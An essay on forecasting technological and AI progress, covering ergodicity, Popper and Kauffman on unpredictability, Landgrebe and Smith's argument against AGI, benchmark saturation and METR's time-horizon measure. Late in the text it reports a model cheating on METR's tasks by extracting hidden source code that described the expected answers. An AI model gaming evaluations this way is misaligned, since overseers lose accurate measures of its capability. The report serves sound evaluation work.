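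Technologies also resemble coins from a bag, because each has its own rate of progress. The cost of transistors has fallen much faster than that of most chemicals, and the average rate across all technologies would be a bad forecast for either. A forecaster can mostly ignore other technologies once a technology has a long record, but they matter more when the record is short. Laplace's rule similarly gives a 75% chance of heads after two heads in two tosses, not 100%, because the forecaster still gives weight to the other coins that could have been drawn. Sievert and colleagues applied the same logic to new energy technologies by borrowing a learning rate from similar older ones.

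Forecasters have to use the records of other technologies to estimate how often rare events happen, even when the technology they are forecasting has a long record. Most technologies have had few large jumps or none, so one technology's history cannot show how often to expect them. Grace's estimate of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend comes from pooling many technologies. Applying it to a particular trend assumes that an average over many histories describes that trend. Ergodicity would justify that assumption, but technologies differ, so the forecaster has to look for a group of trends similar to the one being forecast.

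Yearly changes can also stop being stationary. Processor clock speed, for example, grew steadily until it stalled in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts kept rising. A forecaster in 2004 needed to ask which features of the process were likely to stay stable, and for how long. Asking whether the semiconductor industry was ergodic would not have helped them tell these two trends apart.

To make a five-year forecast from ten years of data, a forecaster needs the yearly changes to keep roughly the same distribution for fifteen years. This is a much weaker requirement than strict stationarity, which has to last forever. Hindcasts can show how often past technologies have met it. To judge whether it will hold for the next five years, the forecaster also has to know something about what determines progress, such as the voltage limits of transistors. It is harder to say whether any such features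 exist in a complex system, whose parts and rules may themselves change.

Writers on AI sometimes use "ergodic" more loosely, to mean that a system's training data resemble the cases it will later handle. Mind Matters' *The Secret Ingredient for AI* gives chess and electricity demand as examples. The rules of chess never change, and power companies have records of many ordinary days, though too few Thanksgivings to predict the surge in demand from roasting turkeys. In this sense coin tosses are not ergodic, because earlier tosses do not help to predict the next one. Mathematicians would call the same tosses ergodic, so readers have to check which meaning a writer on AI intends.

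Mind Matters also claims that inventions are not ergodic in the looser sense, because nothing in the past explains them. It then suggests that the long history of surprising inventions is a reason to expect more. The two claims are compatible because a forecaster may be able to predict how often inventions arrive but not what they will be.

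## Do complex systems resemble their past?

Some of a complex system's totals and averages resemble their past values, though its details often don't. Such a system has many interacting parts, its behaviour feeds back on itself, and its parts and rules can change. Economies and living things are the usual examples, but the research and industry behind a technology also qualify. Scholars in several fields have found limits on forecasting these systems and have argued that nobody can forecast them from their past, but they have not shown that a trend in a technology's cost or performance can't be extrapolated.

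### New knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have discovered laws of historical development:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

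Popper defends the second premise on logical grounds. Someone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery.

Popper accepted that trends exist but denied that they are laws. A trend depends on certain conditions, and one that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade if those conditions change. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he wrote that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, would not help anyone foresee that it will turn into a butterfly. Technology forecasters are in a better position because they can check the records of many technologies to see how often others changed course. But they lack this advantage when a technology is unlike any before it.

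A column on Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable outcomes. Most trend forecasters could defend their own work the same way.

The best reply to Popper is that predicting the content of a discovery is different from predicting how fast discoveries will improve some measured quantity. Chip engineers in 1975 could not have described the manufacturing methods of 2005, but Moore's law held up fairly well over that period. Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge. Technological progress is clearly one of them, yet in hindcasts on dozens of technologies, forecast errors grew with lead time in a regular way.

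The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not even consider them unlikely. In his view, a forecaster who extends a trend without explaining why it has continued is only guessing.

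That is too harsh as a general verdict. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used only past costs and were still accurate enough to be useful. Deutsch is more convincing about which trends will break. In 2004, for example, a forecaster needed to understand why chips heat up to see that the trend in clock speed was likely to break but the trend in transistor counts was not.

### New possibilities

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution differs from the systems physicists study because nobody can list its possible outcomes in advance. To calculate how a pendulum will swing, a physicist must know which variables matter, such as the pendulum's length, and what values they can take. In NECSI's *The End of a Physics Worldview*, Kauffman says that biologists don't know which variables will matter in the future of evolution, so they cannot write laws of motion for it.

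His standard example is the swim bladder, an air-filled organ that many fish use to control their depth. It evolved from the lungs of earlier fish, and nobody who studied those lungs could have listed every use they might evolve to serve. The swim bladder also gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, call such niches "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can state them in advance.

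The argument has three steps:

1. To derive a system's future from laws, or to give every outcome a probability, a forecaster needs a list of its possible states.
2. Evolution and economies keep creating possibilities that nobody could have listed.
3. Therefore nobody can derive their future from laws or give every outcome a probability.

*Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (Felin, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) applies this to business. It argues that entrepreneurs do not search through a fixed set of strategies, because the set grows, although scientists can still explain the new strategies. Kauffman says in Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering* that life creates an "adjacent possible", a set of new possibilities that opens up further ones. For example, smartphones made ride-hailing apps possible.

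A forecaster can accept all of this and still predict a quantity whose possible values are known in advance. The cost of solar power per watt will be a positive number whatever the panels are made of. Statisticians can even estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. A rule developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / items seen so far

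Suppose a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies in a forest, and 40 species appeared only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 40/1,000, or 4%. The collector can estimate this without knowing what the new species looks like.

The rule assumes that the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others. Kauffman could answer that in evolution and economies, that population keeps changing. The estimate is therefore useful only while the change is slow compared with the forecast's lead time. A new possibility can also make the quantity being forecast unimportant. For example, a perfect forecast of candle prices would have been little help in predicting the cost of lighting once electric lamps arrived.

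### Changing behaviour

People also respond to policies and to forecasts. The economist Robert Lucas built an influential argument on this in a 1976 paper, "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique":

1. The relations that economists find in data result from people's decisions.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do.
3. A new policy changes what people expect.
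4. Therefore a relation measured under the old policy may fail under the new one.

The usual illustration is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government might see this in the data and decide to hold inflation at 6%, hoping to cut unemployment from 5% to 3% and keep it there. This works at first. But once firms and workers expect 6% inflation, they set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. The underlying equation never changed, but the relation in the old data held only because expectations had stayed at 2%.

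Lucas accepted that the economic models of his time could make good short-term forecasts, but he objected to using them to compare policies that the government had not yet tried. His argument gives forecasters a reason to ask whether policies or expectations are about to change, but does not show that every relation in past data will fail. Economists have responded by building models on features they expect to change less with policy, such as people's preferences.

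A change in policy can break a technology trend. For example, solar installations are expected to fall after China's policy changes. Expectations can also keep a trend going. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned their investments around Moore's law for decades, which helped it continue. Forecasts of danger can slow a trend if they persuade people to be more cautious, and some AI developers paused training in 2026 over safety concerns.

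### The case that human-level AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do. In simplified form, their argument runs:

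1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what is impossible for purely mathematical reasons. They say AGI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

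The third premise rests on seven features of complex systems. The table follows the list in a 2023 review by the philosopher Jonathan Simon, *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Change and evolution | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part or interaction can appear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact differently, and a part's role can change |
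| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the states the system could be in do not predict its path |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Small initial differences can become large ones |

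Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument with more emphasis on non-ergodicity. Developers train an AI system by reducing its average error on n past examples:

average error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average reliably predicts future errors only if future examples come from the same probability distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution will always differ and good past results do not guarantee future accuracy.

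This reasoning has two gaps. First, non-ergodicity does not imply that the distribution changes. The coin from the bag is non-ergodic, but its bias never changes. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that the environment is non-stationary in ways that matter to the system. Second, even if that claim is true, the lack of a guarantee that the system will cope with new situations would not mean that it must fail, and people have no such guarantee either.

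Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, who think the mind obeys the laws of physics. If a physical brain can cope with hurricanes and conversations without a complete mathematical model of either, it is unclear why a machine would need one.

Simon similarly argues that people cope with a complex world using rough and often mistaken models, and that some of their best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models. If rough models are enough for people, they may be enough for machines; otherwise, people don't cope either, and an AGI wouldn't have to. He also doubts that good approximations are impossible in principle. Physicists have no general exact solution for how three bodies move under gravity, yet NASA has steered a spacecraft into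 one asteroid and brought back a sample from another.

Simon next objects that a model can reproduce how a type of system generally behaves without predicting exactly what any one system will do. Meteorologists cannot say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, software might never predict what a particular person will do next, but it could still be an intelligent system of the same general type. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would then count against copying an individual mind into a computer, but not against AGI.

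Computers can also have many of the seven features. Simon notes that training a neural network is non-ergodic, because the network can get stuck in one of many possible solutions and never reach the others. Training can also be nearly chaotic. So even if intelligence had to come from a complex system, that would not rule out one running on a computer.

The computer scientist William Rapaport disputes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that they show at most that no known mathematical method can fully model a complex system, not that no method could. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable to the mathematical proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Instead they argue that the necessary mathematics would be a greater advance than calculus and that leading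 physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought it would never come. Rapaport sees no established law of physics that rules out AGI in the way that such laws rule out perpetual motion machines.

Rapaport also denies that an AGI would need a perfect model. A self-driving car, for example, needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but its reliability doesn't have to be mathematically provable. He adds that every useful model leaves things out, because a mind that tried to take in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act.

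In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith move closer to Rapaport's position. They say they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once its equations and starting conditions are known. But they claim that nobody can obtain these for a brain, which contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and they call this "in-practice unobtainability". That claim is about what people will be able to measure and model, and it is harder to establish than one that already has a mathematical proof.

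Some evidence supports their view of brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still cannot model its behaviour. This makes emulating a human brain look very difficult, but it matters for AGI only if AGI requires emulation. Current AI systems do not emulate brains, so that premise is probably the weakest in the argument. The same review calls it an open question whether any mathematics could fully model a complex system.

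### Benchmarks and open problems

Many people take rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as evidence against Landgrebe and Smith. Landgrebe and Smith reply that contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into a system's training data, makes the scores unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report results on the benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

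Contamination raises scores, but some of the flaws OpenAI found would have lowered them, because the tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models solved only about 23% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit contamination, while similar models solved more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer problems are harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. They also concede that bad benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible.

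Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep using new material, because in their view a machine cannot handle text unlike anything it was trained on. A good test of this is a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, since no training data can contain its answer.

An episode from 2025 shows why this condition matters. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, objected that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature.

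*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a stricter test that Bloom later helped build with Epoch AI. He chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. AI systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They had no internet access and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem.

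In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each tried every problem once. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, disproving one statement for $218 and proving another for $247. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The table's last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that lists every known solution, including any by people.

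| Attempts | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Each of the other four models, official run | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

Contamination cannot explain Astra's solutions, because the latest published training cutoff of any model that Epoch AI tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. Luck is also unlikely to explain them, since Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. Models from several companies had already solved a different open problem, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

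Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would be unable to handle new material, so a few genuine successes are stronger evidence against their view than Astra's failures on most of the 68 problems are for it. Some of those failures may also reflect the work of writing proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

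The results are weaker evidence against the rest of their argument. A mathematical problem has fixed rules and a definite answer, unlike a conversation or a business, so solving one doesn't show whether a system can cope when its surroundings change. Astra could also use known methods from its training data and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Human mathematicians build on known methods too, but Astra's success doesn't show how it would do with little earlier work to build on.

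Epoch AI's fixed set of problems is also a better measure of how often AI succeeds than companies' own announcements. OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026. Willison (2026), commenting on *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such announcements as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

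### When the rate is easier to predict than the content

If progress comes from many small and partly independent contributions, good and bad surprises mostly cancel out, so total progress is fairly regular even though nobody can predict next year's individual inventions.

Suppose that a year's progress is the sum of n contributions, each with an average size of m and a standard deviation of s. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average total is n · m, and its variance is s² · (n + n(n − 1)ρ). Dividing the standard deviation of the total by its average gives

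relative spread = (s/m) · √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

The table assumes that s equals m, so that a single contribution is very hard to predict.

| Number of contributions | Spread if independent | Spread if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32% |

With 100 independent contributions, the year's total will usually be within about 10% of its average, even if the forecaster cannot describe any of them beforehand. A weak correlation between contributions removes most of this predictability. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the spread stays above about 32% of the average, however many contributions there are.

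The rate of progress becomes hard to predict when one contribution is much larger than the rest, as nuclear fission was in the history of explosives. It also becomes hard to predict when the same cause affects every contributor. In the mid-2000s, all chip designers ran into the same limit on voltage, so clock speeds stopped rising even though there were many designers. A change in the number of contributions can also make progress hard to predict, as happened when governments lost interest in building faster jets.

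Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. Within about three months, 17 of his 68 had solutions, far more than a forecaster would have expected from extending the earlier count. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October 2026. Since the solutions did not come from many independent researchers each making a little progress, there was little reason to expect a steady rate.

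### Can unpredictability show that something will never happen?

Unpredictability is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, whether they give a date for AGI or say that nobody will ever build one. Anyone who says it will never be built is predicting what scientists and engineers will fail to discover. If Popper was right that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can make that prediction from past trends or from the complexity of the world.

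A known law can justify saying that something will never happen. Popper thought that scientific theories can exclude some events even when they cannot predict which of the remaining possibilities will occur. For example, physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine without forecasting what engineers will do. Landgrebe and Smith claim to have an argument of this kind, so its strength depends largely on whether their premises are as secure as the laws of physics.

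An argument that needs several premises can be weak even if each premise is plausible. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of three claims: that emulating the brain is the only way to AGI, that emulation requires a predictive model, and that no such model is possible. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. AGI might still be impossible for some other reason, but this argument would not justify confidently saying "never".

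One of the narrower claims in Landgrebe and Smith's book, published in August 2022, was that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did produce such replies, although he denied that it understood them.

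## What do graphs of AI progress measure?

The best-known graphs of AI progress measure how well systems perform tasks that a computer can grade. They are good evidence that AI has improved quickly at these tasks over many years. They are weaker evidence of how fast it is improving now, and they show little about what a system further along the trend line could do.

### Why benchmark scores flatten

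A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% has a ceiling that its designers built in. Once a system answers every question correctly, no later system can score higher, however capable it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the effect with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In the table below, α is 1, D is 4, and capability rises by 2 units every year.

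| Year | Capability | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 6 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 10 points |
| 5 | 10 | 99.8% | 2 points |

A forecaster in year 3 who expected the last gain to repeat would predict a score of 126%. An S-shaped curve would forecast the scores correctly, but it levels off because the test has a maximum score, so the scores would flatten even if capability were accelerating.

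Converting scores back into capability is unreliable when scores are near the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, the scores in years 4 and 5 differ by about two answers, so a couple of faulty questions could hide a year's progress. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks reach this stage within years or even months. METR and Epoch AI have each tried to build a scale that lasts longer.

### METR's time horizon

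METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR estimates it in five steps:

1. Researchers assemble tasks that take people between a second and about 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
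2. Professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a usable time, an expert estimates one.
3. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the leading systems.

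Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR (2026), sets out the curve in the fourth step. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A β of about 0.6 reproduces both figures and gives the following chances of success.

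| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 72 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 120 hours | 20% |

Someone who needs a system to succeed four times out of five can therefore rely on it only for tasks about a tenth as long as the headline figure. In a post for METR on the measure's limitations, Kwa (2026) adds that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. Nobody can yet measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in fewer than 1% of them.

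If an AI system has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, retrying the ones it fails helps less than that rate suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

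Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method did not force the points onto a straight line.

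### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses the formula for benchmark scores given above, in which each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. These values are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that best reproduce all the known scores.

Epoch AI can put different benchmarks on the same scale because some models have been tested on several of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 1, and a model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. The second must be 2 units harder. If a newer model scores 88% on the second, it is 2 units more capable than the older model and should score about 98% on the first, even if nobody has tested it there. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one without starting a new graph.

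Ho and colleagues fitted a scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores don't determine the size of a unit or the position of zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published ECI uses the same method with different units and newer data.

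The index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially, but the two graphs are compatible. Ho and colleagues found that capability C corresponds roughly to

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 to C over a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the units of the graph.

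The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which its designers acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index could therefore rise while some skills hardly improve. Estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have yet scored well on them.

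### Which years to fit

The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on the trend line's start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, with doubling times for three periods. The best system in that release, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. The last column of the table extends each rate for two years from that point.

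| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6× | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1,600 hours |

At 167 working hours a month, these forecasts range from under two weeks to nearly ten months of human work. The starting value is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, but this affects the forecasts much less than the choice of rate does.

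As with the cost of rocket launches, a forecaster has to choose between a long record and a short one that may better reflect the current pace. Here, extrapolating the fastest rate for only two years gives a forecast 23 times as high as extrapolating the slowest.

Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, although the AI systems had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

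In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The forecasts in the table start from the uncorrected figure.

The baseline period can matter just as much on an index. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and reported in November on the company's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats, including that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up would be a return to normal. The choice of models also mattered, since an earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest unreleased models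 was 1.7.

### Equal multiples of human time

METR's graph gives the same height to every doubling of the time horizon, but some doublings are much easier than others. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced that line with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

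The average difficulty of tasks for AI hardly rose as the time a person needs to complete them increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to some groups of related tasks and predicting results on the others. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

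They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their method estimates each system's underlying ability, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore measure ability better than it measures the length of task a system can do. The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024, because the estimated abilities follow nearly the same path as the horizons.

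The finding matters more for extrapolation because nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the longest tasks METR has tested. If tasks that take humans a month are no harder for AI than tasks that take a week, a small improvement could raise the horizon fourfold, but if difficulty rises steeply over that range, AI could keep improving while the horizon hardly moves.

### Too few long tasks

METR's task set has no fixed maximum score, but it has a practical ceiling because it contains few tasks that the best systems fail. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in 2025, when the leading systems had horizons of one to four hours and the original set had only 14 tasks of that length.

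With so few long tasks, results on short ones can distort the estimate. In a note for METR, Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few real failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. More long tasks would have constrained the curve at those lengths.

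Barry also left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, mainly because it removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true time. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best systems. He roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. METR's published 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all these alternatives.

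METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and cheating by models has made them even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

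| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these values robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as evidence that the trend continued, because it relies partly on that trend.

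On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

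### Beyond tasks that a computer can grade

Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of task, even where the trends look similar. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use (operating a computer through its screen). Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which amounts to three or four years of progress at a doubling time of seven months. The measure hardly works in some fields, such as video understanding, where the time humans took on a task was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

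Software tasks suit the measure better, but METR's come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most real work is less tidy and often depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a large body of code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

Such tasks may also make progress look faster than it is, for two reasons. Kwa, writing for METR, explains that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. AI companies can also train models on automatically graded tasks by rewarding the attempts that pass. A benchmark of similar tasks will then tend to overstate how well the models do on other kinds of tasks.

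Using OpenAI's records of its own research work, *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These estimates imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this work, whereas in June METR, using its usual rule, had estimated a horizon of more than 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

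Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in real jobs, and that the gap is widening. There is good evidence that AI can do less in real jobs than the graph suggests, but the evidence that the gap is widening is less clear. OpenAI's success rates had risen quickly from 23% and 13% in March, but Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. Four months is a short record, and success varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

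### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

A line drawn through tasks that AI can already do may reveal little about tasks it can't do at all. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do. There is no trend to extend for the others, and he thinks that people who extrapolate usually imagine future AI as a better version of today's.

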